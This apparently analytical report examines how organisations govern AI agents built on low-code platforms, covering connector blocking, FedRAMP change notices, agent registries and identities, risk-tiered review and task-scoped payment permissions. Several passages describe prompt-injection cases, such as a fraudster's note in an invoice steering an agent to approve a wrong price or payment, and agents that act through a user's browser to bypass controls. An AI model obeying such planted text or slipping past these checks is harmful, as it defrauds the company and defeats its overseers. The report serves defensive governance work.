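The independent sources don't establish whether the controls work. OWASP's list is advice from security practitioners, and it doesn't measure how often each risk occurs or how much any remedy helps. Its real-world examples are the 2021 exposure, a study of flaws in AI-written code, and a database that a no-code vendor left open to the internet. The Power Pages cases show that exposures continued after Microsoft changed the default for portals, but we can't tell whether exposures became more or less common without knowing how many sites were in use. A blocked connector probably prevents some leaks, but how much the whole set of controls reduced incidents is unproven.

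### Fixed steps and chosen steps

Even if these controls worked well for workflows, they might work less well for agents. A table in Microsoft's own playbook contrasts the "static logic" of traditional apps with the "dynamic behavior" of agents. This difference is the main objection to reusing the old controls unchanged.

Suppose the accounts clerk had built a workflow instead of an agent. When an invoice arrives on the company's standard form, the workflow reads the supplier number and price and looks up the price in the contract. If the two prices match, it marks the invoice ready to pay. Otherwise, it emails the clerk. The clerk chose every step, including the address the email goes to, and a colleague could check them all in five minutes. A fraudster's note at the foot of the invoice would have no effect, because no step reads it. But the workflow would fail whenever a supplier used a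 different form, which is why the clerk might prefer an agent.

An agent with the same connectors chooses its own sequence of actions. With five possible actions and up to four steps per invoice, it could follow any of 780 sequences (5 + 25 + 125 + 625), and its instructions don't show which one it will take.

| Control | Effect on a fixed workflow | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a connector | Prevents any use of it | The same |
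| Separate environments | Keep its stored data apart from other teams' | The same, but neither is confined if its connectors reach company systems |
| Sharing limit | Caps who can use it | Caps who can open it, but outsiders can still send it text |
| Deletion when the owner leaves | Removes it | The same |
| Reading it before release | Reveals every step | Reveals the goal and the permitted actions |

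Connector groups restrict workflows and agents equally, but the combinations they permit are more dangerous in an agent. In the retailer's case, customer records leave by email only if the marketing assistant builds a workflow that sends them. The assistant could also use the same two connectors to build an agent that answers customers' emails. If that agent can choose whom to write to, a customer may be able to get it to send out other people's records, even though the assistant never intended it to send records to anyone. Both cases comply with the same data policy.

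Low-code workflows share some of the risks of AI agents. They can branch too, and many handle text from strangers. OWASP includes injection attacks among its ten risks for ordinary low-code apps as well as for AI. Fixed steps give a reviewer a better chance of finding a mistake, but they don't guarantee it. The 2021 portals behaved in an entirely fixed way, and reviewers still missed the open lists.

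Microsoft's IT department seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It generally governs the container, meaning the environment or site that holds an agent, but it found that it also needed to control how widely people share agents and how much material agents can read, and to have information about how agents behave. These additions fit Microsoft's advice to extend the old system, but they also show that the old system wasn't enough.

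The clerk could combine the two and get some of the benefits of each. The agent would read invoices in any format and pass the supplier number and price to a fixed workflow, which would compare the price with the contract and update the payment record. A fraudster might still trick the agent into reporting the wrong price, so a bad invoice could get through. But if the agent could reach the payment system only through that workflow, it couldn't change a supplier's bank account, because the workflow has no step for that.

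## How far can product approval be made to cover the agents?

The accounts clerk would have to choose to build the agent that way. An administrator could instead require this by blocking the payment connector and letting agents reach the payment system only through the fixed workflow. That limit would apply to every agent in the company, including those the administrator doesn't know about.

### The case for the platform

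Every agent that staff build in Copilot Studio also runs there, so administrators can block an action for all of them without first finding each one. This matters a great deal at the scale of GenAI.mil, where users built 100,000 agents in five weeks. The block works without the makers' cooperation or knowledge. If the platform gives agents no way to contact outsiders, a clerk who has never heard of prompt injection can't build one that emails contracts to strangers.

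The vendor can also repair every customer's agents at once. When Microsoft patched ShareLeak, the flaw that let outsiders extract data from Copilot Studio agents, it fixed the platform. If each maker had needed to fix their own agent, the agents whose makers no longer maintained them would probably still be vulnerable.

Some officials who authorize platforms argue that one authorization covers whatever people build inside. The U.S. Army's *Army Low-Code/No-Code Development Guidance* (2025) requires each low-code platform to operate within a "clear cybersecurity boundary". Once the authorizing official certifies the platform, every app on it inherits the platform's security controls and needs no authorization to operate (ATO) of its own. The Army has hundreds of business systems to modernize, most of them for routine transactions, and wants replacements to be much easier to build.

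The Army does supervise these apps. Each one has an owner who manages access to its data, and the platform's owner must track usage, test for vulnerabilities and report every quarter. This seems enough for an app that books training rooms, but the memo doesn't mention AI agents. One of the platforms it approves is Army 365, the Army's version of Microsoft 365. If the Army counts agents built there as low-code apps, they won't need separate authorization either.

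Other government platforms offer less coverage. The Air Force's low-code platform, Mach5, covers just over 68% of the required controls, according to McDonald's *Air Force’s Mach5 Receives Authority to Operate*. The General Services Administration runs Cloud.gov, where agencies host their own applications. According to *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process*, the platform handles about 155 of the 323 required controls, shares another 98 with the customer, and leaves about 70 to the customer alone. Each hosted system still needs its own authority to operate, which most agencies issue within 6 to 12 weeks. Customers must also secure their application's "business logic", according to Cloud.gov's *Security Compliance Overview*. This roughly means making sure that nobody can abuse the rules the application follows.

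Cloud.gov's approach is more careful, but no agency could spend six weeks on each of 100,000 agents. The Army's approach can handle that many, but its officials would accept the risk of agents they know almost nothing about. An organisation can get much of the benefit of both by approving a range of agents.

### Approving a range of agents

An approval of this kind would state which agents staff may build, as well as naming the product. For the accounts department, it might include these conditions:

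- **Connectors and actions:** Agents may read the accounts inbox and the supplier contracts. They may mark an invoice of up to $5,000 ready to pay, and email the accounts team.
- **Defaults:** Everything else is off, including web requests and calls to other agents.
- **Credentials:** Agents never use their maker's credentials.
- **Logs:** The platform records what each agent read and did, and makers can't turn this off.
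- **Stopping:** An administrator can stop one agent, or all of them, within 15 minutes.
- **Changes:** Adding a connector, an action or a new way to start an agent requires a fresh review.

The reviewer then only needs to consider the worst agent that fits these conditions. That agent would mark every invoice of up to $5,000 ready to pay, including fraudulent ones. At 200 invoices a day, it could approve up to $1 million a day, which is probably too much. If the payment system also caps agents' combined approvals at $50,000 a day, the worst case falls to that amount, and the company can decide whether it could afford that. The reviewer can work this out without reading any agent's instructions.

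The Army took a step in this direction in 2024 by clarifying which low-code activities it allows on its data platforms (Edwards, 2024, *Army Releases Data Platform Guidance*). The Defense Department has a fuller precedent for software teams. Under DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, a team with a continuous authority to operate (ATO) can keep deploying new subsystems inside an authorized boundary as long as they stay within agreed risk tolerances. To qualify, the team needs an existing ATO with no findings rated High or Very High. Qualified outsiders must try to break in within 90 days and then every year. If monitoring finds a problem beyond the agreed thresholds, the department's chief information security officer can revoke the continuous ATO.

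This is a good model for agents, but the department also assesses the developers' skills and processes and relies on tools that scan their code. The accounts clerk has no such training, and a code scanner has nothing to examine in the agent's three sentences of instructions. Ordinary staff should therefore get a much narrower range than a software team.

Some platforms already come with a short list of connectors. As of early 2026, Microsoft offered only a limited set in its Government Community Cloud (GCC) and few third-party connectors in the stricter GCC High and Defense Department clouds, according to Miller's *Power Platform Limitations* (2023, since updated). Miller counts this as a gap in features, and most makers would agree, but it shows that a vendor can sell the same product with far fewer connections.

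Customers can't assume that a vendor has turned risky features off. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) recommends that vendors start administrative and other privileged accounts on secure settings, but doesn't require it. An accounts clerk wouldn't normally have a privileged account, so the recommendation wouldn't cover the clerk's settings.

A strict ban on makers' credentials would also rule out the invoice agent and every other agent that starts when an event occurs, because event triggers in Copilot Studio accept only the maker's own account. The company could make an exception for triggers, or have its IT department build these agents while signed in to an account created for that purpose. The second option is safer, but makers would have to wait for IT.

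The required logs have to cover the agent's work as well as the platform's. Under Cloud.gov's *Shared Responsibilities*, the platform logs its own events and customers log what their applications do. With only the platform's logs, the company might learn that the invoice agent ran at 10:04 but not which invoice it read or what it changed. According to ExecutiveGov, an August Army memo requires the owners of AI tools and low-code platforms to keep records of users' prompts and the content the AI generates.

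Administrators also need a way to stop agents directly, because a data policy change can take up to 24 hours to reach existing agents.

### Features added after approval

The condition about changes depends on the customer finding out about them. *Approved software is creating a new shadow AI blind spot*, a column in the trade publication MSSP Alert, argues that vendors are adding AI features almost daily to products that customers vetted months or years ago, and often turning them on by default. It cites a survey in which the average business used more than 100 online applications, too many for most companies to read every release note. The column suggests having an AI agent scan the notes each day for new AI features. This takes little effort, but it depends on the vendor describing the feature clearly.

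In April 2026 Microsoft announced that Agent Builder was available in GCC and GCC High, clouds that US government agencies were already using. GCC users could also publish agents from Copilot Studio, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft expands Copilot agentic tools in government clouds* (2026). Microsoft described the new features as "compliant by design". The requirements Nextgov lists cover where data stays, whether the cloud is isolated and which personnel have access, but they don't limit what an agent may do with the data.

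#### From permission to notice

Until 2026, FedRAMP generally expected vendors to get the government's permission before significantly changing an authorized service. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that vendors could give notice instead. The new process was optional at first, but FedRAMP's rules make it compulsory in stages during 2026 and 2027.

FedRAMP had given its reasons in a draft the year before. It called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed the adoption of new features, raised costs and encouraged vendors to run separate versions for government. It also argued that no single agency should be able to block an improvement that other agencies might use. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2026) notes that the White House budget office had already asked for a process that didn't require advance approval.

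These are strong reasons not to hold up a new database or a better encryption module. FedRAMP wanted to spare officials from repeating reviews of "complex engineering decisions", and most agencies have little to add to those reviews. But an agency's own judgment matters in deciding whether its clerks should be able to build agents that change payment records.

#### FedRAMP's four kinds of change

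NIST defines a *significant change* as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires the vendor to sort each significant change into one of four categories. The vendor first checks whether it is a certification class change, then whether it is routine recurring, then whether it is transformative, and classifies any other change as adaptive.

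| Category | What it covers | What the vendor must do | FedRAMP's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification class change | A change likely to move the whole service to another class, such as B to C | Get a new assessment | None |
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance, such as ordinary patches | Nothing; FedRAMP discourages formal notices | None |
| Transformative | A change with substantive new risks that are likely to affect earlier risk decisions | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the result | A new AI capability that affects customers' data in a different way |
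| Adaptive | A change that isn't routine but needs no in-depth assessment of new risks | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing | New models in an approved AI service, without exposing customers' data to new services |

FedRAMP added both AI examples after its first drafts, and it expects most changes that don't happen regularly to be adaptive.

Adding an agent builder is clearly a significant change if its agents can write to other systems. It isn't routine and wouldn't normally change the certification class, so the vendor has to classify it as either adaptive or transformative. Under FedRAMP (2026), transformative changes typically introduce major features that may change how customers use the service. Another test is whether customers must do new or significantly different things to meet their responsibilities. Agencies would need new rules about who may build agents and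 what those agents can reach, so an agent builder meets both tests and should count as transformative.

A vendor could reasonably classify a more limited builder as an adaptive change. If the builder only lets users save instructions for an approved assistant, with the same model and the same files, their data goes nowhere new. But the vendor might later add write actions and event triggers one at a time and call each addition adaptive. Agencies would then learn of each addition only after it arrived, even though the additions together had turned a search assistant into something like the invoice agent.

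When a vendor adds a new model to an approved AI service, FedRAMP's example treats the change as adaptive. If makers or the vendor then switch agents to the new model, the agents may choose different steps even though their instructions are the same. An agency that tested an important agent with the old model should test it again, but it may learn about the new model up to two weeks late.

Vendors decide whether a change is adaptive or transformative. In its 2025 draft guidance, FedRAMP called them "solely responsible" for this classification, and the 2026 rules require them to keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. This gives vendors some reason to be careful, but they also have a reason to prefer adaptive, because calling a change transformative means waiting about six weeks.

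FedRAMP's first draft had stronger protections for transformative changes than the 2026 rules. An independent assessor had to agree before the vendor went ahead, and vendors were supposed to opt agencies out automatically where possible. The 2026 rules only recommend an assessor's review, and only when a person's judgement is necessary, and they have no opt-out for agencies. An automatic opt-out would have especially suited agent builders, because an agency could have left the feature off until it had decided on a permitted range.

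An agency normally can't veto a change, because FedRAMP requires agencies to let certified vendors follow its rules, but it can turn a feature off if the vendor provides a setting for this. It can also withdraw its own ATO, though few agencies would stop using their office software because of one new feature. The most practical option is probably to require in the ATO that new ways of building agents stay off until someone has reviewed them, and to use the six weeks' notice to find the setting that turns them off.

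### Is a new agent a change to the product?

FedRAMP's notification rules apply to changes that vendors make to their own products, so an agent that a customer builds doesn't count as a change to the vendor's service. FedRAMP also defines customers' data as whatever an agency's users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" for processing, which seems to include the instructions a clerk types into an agent builder. It would make little sense for Microsoft to notify the whole government each time a clerk in one agency built an agent.

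FedRAMP's scope rules exclude some "agents", meaning programs that a vendor supplies for installation on an agency's own systems. This exclusion does not cover AI agents that run in the vendor's cloud.

A new agent can still be a significant change to the agency's own system, which has its own ATO. NIST's definition of a significant change applies to that system too, and agencies set their own criteria for using it. An agent that connects the personnel database to email would probably meet those criteria, but the official responsible for the ATO may never hear about it.

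Approving a range solves much of this problem. An agent inside the range isn't a significant change, because the official has already accepted the risk of the worst agent the range allows. An agent outside the range needs a new decision before anyone can run it, and the platform should block it until then. The agency doesn't need a separate ATO for each agent, and the official knows what the ATO covers.

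### NIST's planned rules for agents

Agencies could write such a range more easily if they had a standard to start from. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, that federal agencies use for all their systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes *control overlays*, which adapt the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting controls, modifying them and filling in specific values. An overlay for agents could, for example, add a rule to the existing control on limiting access rights that no agent may use its maker's credentials.

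In an August concept paper, NIST (2025) proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The second would be useful for cases like the invoice agent that calls the treasury agent. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline for a different category, predictive AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), both agent overlays were still only proposed on 20 October 2026, 14 months after the concept paper. The main news on the project page that day was that the project had been renamed from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI".

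For now, agencies therefore have to write their own ranges of allowed actions, though they can use NIST's existing controls, most of which apply to agents as well as to other software.

### Risks that a range can't limit

A range works well for harms that require a particular connector or action, such as changing a supplier's bank details. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, although a flaw in the platform could still undo it.

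Approving a range works less well when the action that makes the agent useful can also cause harm. The company can cap the cost of the invoice agent's mistakes, but it can't use the range to prevent all of them.

Some harms involve only actions that the company wants agents to take. A recruiter might build an agent that reads job applications from an approved folder, scores them and writes a shortlist in an approved spreadsheet. The agent uses its own account, takes only permitted actions, sends nothing outside the company and leaves a complete log. But it gives low scores to people with gaps in their work history, and so rejects many parents who took time off to raise children.

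NIST's planned overlays probably wouldn't prevent this either. NIST lists reviewing résumés as an example of predictive AI, but the overlays focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A shortlist can be biased even if nobody outside saw the applications, nobody tampered with them and the system was working when the recruiter needed it.

The company could keep all agents out of the applications folder. That would stop the agent that ranks applicants, at least until someone copied the applications elsewhere, but it would also stop an agent that only tells applicants their documents have arrived. Blocking agents whose instructions mention hiring would be easier to get around, because the recruiter could ask for a ranking of "these documents". An agent that ranks suppliers' bids might use the same connectors and actions as the one that ranks applicants, so an administrator can't treat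 them differently without knowing what each is for.

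## Can every agent be registered and approved?

The administrator could tell the recruiter's agent from the one that ranks suppliers' bids if somebody had recorded what each was for. An *agent registry* lists each of an organisation's agents with its owner, purpose and permissions. A company that keeps one can also require someone to approve each agent before it runs.

### Why start with the individual agent?

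Suppose the finance director finds 40 invoices marked ready to pay that nobody in accounts recognises. The director needs to know which agent marked them and who is responsible for that agent, and wants to stop it while the others keep working. If the agent used the clerk's credentials, the payment system's log shows only the clerk's name for the agent's actions, the clerk's own work and the work of any other agent the clerk has built. Disabling the clerk's account would stop the agent but also lock out the clerk.

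The director's problem is much easier to solve if the agent has an *agent identity*, meaning its own account and credentials. The log then shows which agent acted, the registry shows who owns it, and an administrator can disable that one account.

Researchers made a broader version of this argument before most companies had many agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, argues that society needs to know who is using agents, where, how and why. It assesses three ways to find out: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which Chan also co-wrote, compares an AI system's identifier to an aircraft's, which investigators can use to identify a particular plane and look up what is known about others of the same model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, also covers shared systems for shaping how agents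 interact and for remedying the harm they do.

The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. A paper for the foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), concluded that current standards work well for an agent that uses one company's internal tools while its user waits. They may fall short when an agent works unattended, deals with other organisations or serves several people with different access rights. South also wanted agents to stop acting indistinguishably from their users. An agent should be identifiable as an agent and able to prove what its user has allowed it to do.

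In February 2026, NIST proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked what information an agent's identity should include, and whether it should be fixed or change with the task. NIST received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), some of them from companies that build identity products, such as SpruceID (*Comments on Concept Paper*, 2026). Replying for the password manager 1Password, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026, *NIST and AI agents*) said that agent identity is several problems, including how to enrol an agent and how to check that it is the one it claims to be.

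NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that drew on these comments, firmly favoured giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. It warned that people were commonly sharing their own logins with agents instead. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October, but NIST hasn't yet published its planned practical guide. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

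### How an agent gets an identity

Companies can already buy much of what NIST recommends. Many use Microsoft Entra to manage staff accounts, and it now has a service called Entra Agent ID that does the same for agents.

The IT department starts with a *blueprint*, a template that sets permissions and policies for a class of agents. An accounts blueprint might let agents read invoices and supplier contracts. An administrator approves the blueprint once, and every agent created from it inherits its settings, according to Microsoft. Disabling the blueprint shuts down all those agents.

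Entra then creates an identity for the invoice agent from that blueprint. To reach another system, the agent gets a token tied to its own identity's permissions, as Guardz's *The Anatomy of Entra Agent ID* explains. Administrators can see the agent's permissions, the people responsible for it and a log of its sign-ins on its page in Entra, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*.

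If the agent needs more access than its blueprint provides, it can get an *access package*, a bundle of permissions that can have an expiry date. An administrator can assign the package, or the agent or its sponsor can request it from approvers the company has chosen. A company that relies on the blueprint as its limit should therefore check what additional access each agent has received.

The *sponsor* is the person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the company still needs it. Microsoft separates this role from that of the *owner*, who is optional and handles the technical settings. A sponsor can disable the agent but can't change its credentials. Microsoft says that a user who creates an agent identity without naming a sponsor becomes the sponsor by default. The accounts clerk could therefore both make the agent and decide whether to keep it. The clerk's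 manager would be a better sponsor.

When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Microsoft automatically passes the role to the sponsor's manager. This would help if the clerk resigned, but not if the clerk moved to sales. A company can solve this by making the sponsor a group whose membership follows the staff directory, so that whoever works in accounts is responsible for the agent.

Expiry provides some protection even if nobody does this. As the end date of an access package approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension. If the clerk ignores the message, the agent loses that access. Suppliers may have to wait for their money, but that is better than leaving the agent with access for years because nobody remembered it. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, also lists a default policy for inactive agents.

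An agent can have its own identity and still do some of its work under another account. For example, the trigger that starts the invoice agent accepts only the clerk's own account. Automatic identities for Copilot Studio agents are still in preview, and an administrator has to turn them on. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for professional developers, unpublished agents in the same project share one identity. An investigator who found that identity in a log couldn't tell from it which agent had acted, and disabling the identity would affect all of those agents.

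Even with a perfect identity system, someone still has to decide whether to give an agent access. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares identifying an agent to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. An identity system also does not settle who is legally responsible for the agent, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. The company assigns the sponsor's role, but a court may disagree about who is responsible.

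### What a registry can see

The registry in Agent 365, Microsoft's console for managing agents, lists agents connected to Microsoft 365 Copilot, with their data sources and permissions, according to Microsoft. It also identifies agents whose makers have left the company and shows serious security alerts for each agent. An administrator can block or delete an individual agent, or give it a new owner. Microsoft says the detailed information covers only custom agents.

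Coverage is much patchier for agents that run elsewhere:

| Where the agent runs | How it gets into Agent 365 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Agent 365 lists it |
| Amazon's or Google's cloud | An administrator connects the cloud account (preview) |
| Another platform | Its developers add Microsoft's software kit |
| A company computer running Windows | Microsoft's security tools look for particular programs |
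| An employee's own computer | Probably not at all |

Microsoft says it offers the cloud connections because companies often have agents on several vendors' platforms and no single list of them. The first connections cover only Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, according to the company, but it offers the software kit for agents from any platform. Detection on Windows computers began with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and Microsoft (2026) planned to add GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

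A company can list its agents without being able to control them. In *Microsoft Agent 365*, Heil, an independent Microsoft specialist, warned in May 2026 that the console did not yet govern autonomous agents, agents that IT doesn't know about, or Copilot Studio agents that predated the console's release. Heil recommended it for agents that act on behalf of a user. The invoice agent is autonomous, so it belongs to a group the console did not yet govern, and it is the sort of agent the finance director should worry about. Microsoft may have closed some of these gaps since May.

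ServiceNow sells its AI Control Tower as a single place to oversee agents from many vendors. This appeals to a company that has approved five agent builders and doesn't want five consoles. But the Control Tower has the same basic limitation as Agent 365. An agent on an outside platform won't appear unless somebody has connected the Control Tower to that platform or entered the agent by hand.

Most organisations seem to be a long way from a complete registry. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. The rest run them on shared keys (45.6%) or on people's credentials. These figures don't show what share of its agents a typical company has registered. The paper also cites an analysis in which non-human accounts and keys outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 2,000 staff would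 have 288,000 non-human ones. Most presumably belong to ordinary programs, but the company would have to work out which belong to agents.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Pentagon staff built 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil in about five weeks. If the department had required a 30-minute review of each one, the reviews would have taken 51,500 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 200 hours in five weeks, so the department would have needed about 258 reviewers to keep up. If staff had changed each agent once and every change had required another review, it would have needed more than 500.

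A department with three million personnel could find 258 reviewers if it thought the work worthwhile, but most of their time would probably be wasted. The average agent had about 11 sessions, so a 30-minute review would take nearly three minutes per session, often to check a saved prompt that can't change anything. Thirty minutes is also too short for an agent like the clerk's, which a reviewer should test with odd invoices and invoices designed to trick it.

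Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless agents in a row may stop paying attention. NIST warns of a similar problem, *consent fatigue*, in people whose agents keep asking for permission. They get used to clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. A reviewer with a long queue and impatient colleagues has much the same incentive.

The obvious alternative is to sort agents into tiers by risk and review only the most dangerous. A company might use these:

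| Tier | Which agents | What happens before they run |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Those that only read files their users can already open, and run only when asked | Automatic registration |
| Middle | Those that a whole department uses, or that change a team's own records | Automated checks and a sponsor other than the maker |
| High | Those that change payments or personnel records, or act on outsiders' messages unattended | A person's review, with tests |

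Microsoft's IT department reviews agents that employees want to share widely, but that rule alone would not cover the invoice agent, which has only one user.

If only 2% of the GenAI.mil agents needed a review, the load would fall to 2,060 agents and 1,030 hours, or about five reviewers. The 2% is an assumption, and even if it's right, someone has to identify those agents. A person who spent one minute sorting each of the 103,000 agents would need about 1,717 hours, more than the reviews themselves would take, so software has to do most of the sorting.

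Suppose the software catches 90% of the risky agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Reviewers would receive 1,854 risky agents and 5,047 harmless ones, and the department would need about 17 reviewers rather than five. Another 206 risky agents would run without a review. Random checks wouldn't find many of these, since a sample of 1,000 unreviewed agents would contain about two risky ones.

Tiers are still far better than reviewing everything. The department would need about 31 reviewers instead of 258, even if they spent two hours on each of the 1,854 risky agents and half an hour on each harmless one. But the company's safety would then depend more on whether the software sorts agents correctly than on the quality of the reviewers' work.

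### Makers who describe their own risk

The platform can do part of the sorting automatically from its record of each agent's connectors, triggers and credentials. Any agent that can write to the payment system goes into the high tier, so the clerk's invoice agent would go there even if the clerk described it as a filing assistant.

The recruiter's agent is harder to classify. It reads documents from one folder and writes to a spreadsheet, so its permissions put it in the low or middle tier. It belongs in the high tier because its purpose is to rank applicants, and the company normally learns that from the recruiter. The recruiter may not realise that ranking applicants is risky, and one who does also knows that ticking "high risk" could mean waiting weeks for a review.

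Companies can reduce this problem by asking for facts instead of a rating. "Will anyone use the results to decide who gets a job?" is harder to answer wrongly than "Is this agent high risk?" A sponsor from outside the recruiter's team could confirm the answers. The company could also compare them with what the agent later does. If an agent registered to summarise meetings opens 300 CVs, software can flag it for a reviewer.

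None of this stops a maker who is determined to lie, but most makers are honest. Forms will probably be wrong more often because they are out of date, as when the recruiter finds a new use for the agent and doesn't think to update the form.

### Agents that nobody registers

A company can review only the agents it knows about, and some people will never register the agents they build. NIST points out that people often run agents on their own machines with their own accounts, which makes a central list hard to maintain. Such an agent can do anything its user can, and other systems can't easily distinguish it from the user.

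One response is to have the payment system refuse every agent that lacks a registered identity, so a maker who skipped the registry would have an agent that couldn't pay anyone. This works well for agents that connect through the payment system's official interface, but badly for an agent that controls a web browser and clicks the same buttons as the clerk while logged in as the clerk. South warns that such agents bypass the usual controls altogether. The company would have to detect them on its computers or require fresh proof that a person is present before large payments.

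Agents from other organisations are even harder to register and approve, and Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's initial project. A supplier's agent might email the invoice agent all day even though neither company's registry lists both agents.

China has designed a national system that could help with registering agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would link each agent to a verified person or organisation without revealing who that is to the businesses the agent deals with. Two government bodies split the records. The Ministry of Public Security holds the verified identities, and the State Information Center holds the list of which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither can tell who is behind an agent from its own records, so a legal authority has to compel both to hand over what they hold to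 trace one.

The system was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, and the paper contains no results from its use. Two of its four authors work for bodies involved in running the system, but they openly acknowledge its main weakness. Rules and organisation, not mathematics, keep the two agencies separate, so a government that can compel both can identify anyone. The separation therefore gives little protection to a person who fears the government more than the businesses.

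Privacy matters inside a company too. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. A detailed log of the invoice agent also records the clerk's working day in some detail, and an employer could use it to judge the clerk.

The Chinese design links each agent to a person, which is valuable after a fraud, but nobody checks what the agent will do. He and colleagues also acknowledge that the named person may be a front for someone else. Even if every agent in the country were linked to a person, a company would still have to decide which agents to let into its payment system.

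### Changes after approval

An approval applies to the agent as the reviewer saw it. The clerk can later rewrite its instructions or add a connector, and the vendor can replace the model. The agent keeps the same name, sponsor and credentials, so a registry that records only these would show no change. Otsuka and colleagues consider this a basic difference between agents and people, since an agent's behaviour can change a great deal between when it is enrolled and when it acts.

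The company can attach the approval to a particular version of the agent. The registry would store a *hash*, a short code calculated from the agent's instructions and settings that changes if anyone alters even a comma. Before each run, the platform would recalculate the hash and refuse to start the agent if it didn't match the stored one.

If this rule were applied strictly, the clerk would need a new approval even to correct a spelling mistake, and would soon stop making such corrections. A better rule would suspend a high-tier agent only when it gained a new connector, action or trigger, until somebody had reviewed it. Edits to its instructions would start automated tests, and a reviewer would look only at the failures.

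A new model is harder to handle because it affects many agents on the same day. If the vendor replaced the model behind all 2,060 high-tier agents, reviewing them again would take another 1,030 hours. The company could instead save the test cases from each first review, run them all on the new model, and send reviewers only the agents whose results had changed. This would catch many problems, but not those the original reviewer didn't test for.

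Hashes also don't cover what the agent reads. If somebody puts an outdated contract in the suppliers' folder, the invoice agent will approve the wrong price even though its instructions and hash haven't changed.

### Agents that last for seconds

Many agents can now create *sub-agents*, temporary helpers that each do part of a job. The invoice agent might start one for each of the 200 invoices it receives in a day. Over 250 working days, a registry that listed every sub-agent would gain 50,000 entries from one clerk's agent. A 30-minute review is impractical for a sub-agent that exists for 20 seconds, and giving it a password that works for a year would be dangerous.

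Agents created this quickly can still have separate identities if software issues them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity bound to claims that other systems can verify. Cloud companies already do something similar for ordinary programs. Software checks each program as it starts and issues it a certificate that soon expires, so nobody has to enrol each copy by hand. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature part of the technology, but note that the certificate proves only that a trusted program is running, not what the program will do next.

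The company can then register and approve the parent agent and trace each helper back to it. Similarly, in China's system, sub-agents that use the same connection to outside tools as their parent inherit the parent's link to a person without a separate registration.

This preserves accountability, but the parent also has to pass on the right permissions. A helper that reads one invoice needs access only to that invoice and one contract. If it inherits everything the parent can do, a fraudster's note in the invoice could lead it to approve payments to other suppliers. Each handover should therefore narrow the permissions. South found no clear mechanism for ensuring this when agents create further agents, and Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for checking a chain of several handovers. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than current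 access systems can provide.

Until that changes, a reviewer should assume that any helper can do everything its parent can. For the invoice agent, this means judging the parent as if each of its 200 daily helpers could read every contract and approve every invoice.

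## Can permission be tied to the task instead?

The reviewer has to assume the worst about those helpers because the invoice agent has the same permissions whatever it is doing. Suppose the clerk asks it which invoices are overdue, and it reads a few dozen supplier emails to make a list. The clerk then asks it to get one of those invoices paid. The agent needs to change payment records only for the second job, but it could also have changed them during the first, while it was reading text that any outsider might have written.

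A standing approval has to cover both jobs. If it allows payments, the agent can make them even when it is only supposed to be writing a list. If it doesn't, the agent can't do the job that requires them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about email. An agent must be able to send messages when its user wants to update a colleague, but the same ability lets data leak when the user only wants a summary of unread mail.

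A *task-scoped permission* covers one job, has stated limits, and ends when the job does. Some companies already handle staff purchases in a similar way, by giving the employee a virtual card number that works once, up to a set amount. The finance department only has to decide whether it wants that purchase, not how far it trusts the employee with money in general.

### Paying one invoice

Suppose the company has ordered $4,200 worth of paper from a supplier called Harlow, and Harlow's invoice arrives. With task-scoped permission, the payment might work like this:

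1. The clerk selects the invoice and asks the agent to get it paid.
2. Ordinary software, with no AI model involved, looks up the order and issues a permission. The agent may read this invoice and Harlow's contract. It may also mark one payment as ready, to Harlow's bank account on file, for up to $4,200, before 5 p.m.
3. The software signs the permission cryptographically, so the payment system can tell who issued it and whether anyone has altered it.
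4. The agent reads both documents, then asks to mark $4,150 as ready to pay.
5. A checkpoint in front of the payment system compares this request with the permission. The payee matches, the amount is under the limit and it is only 11 a.m., so the request goes through.
6. The permission allowed one payment, so the checkpoint refuses any further ones.

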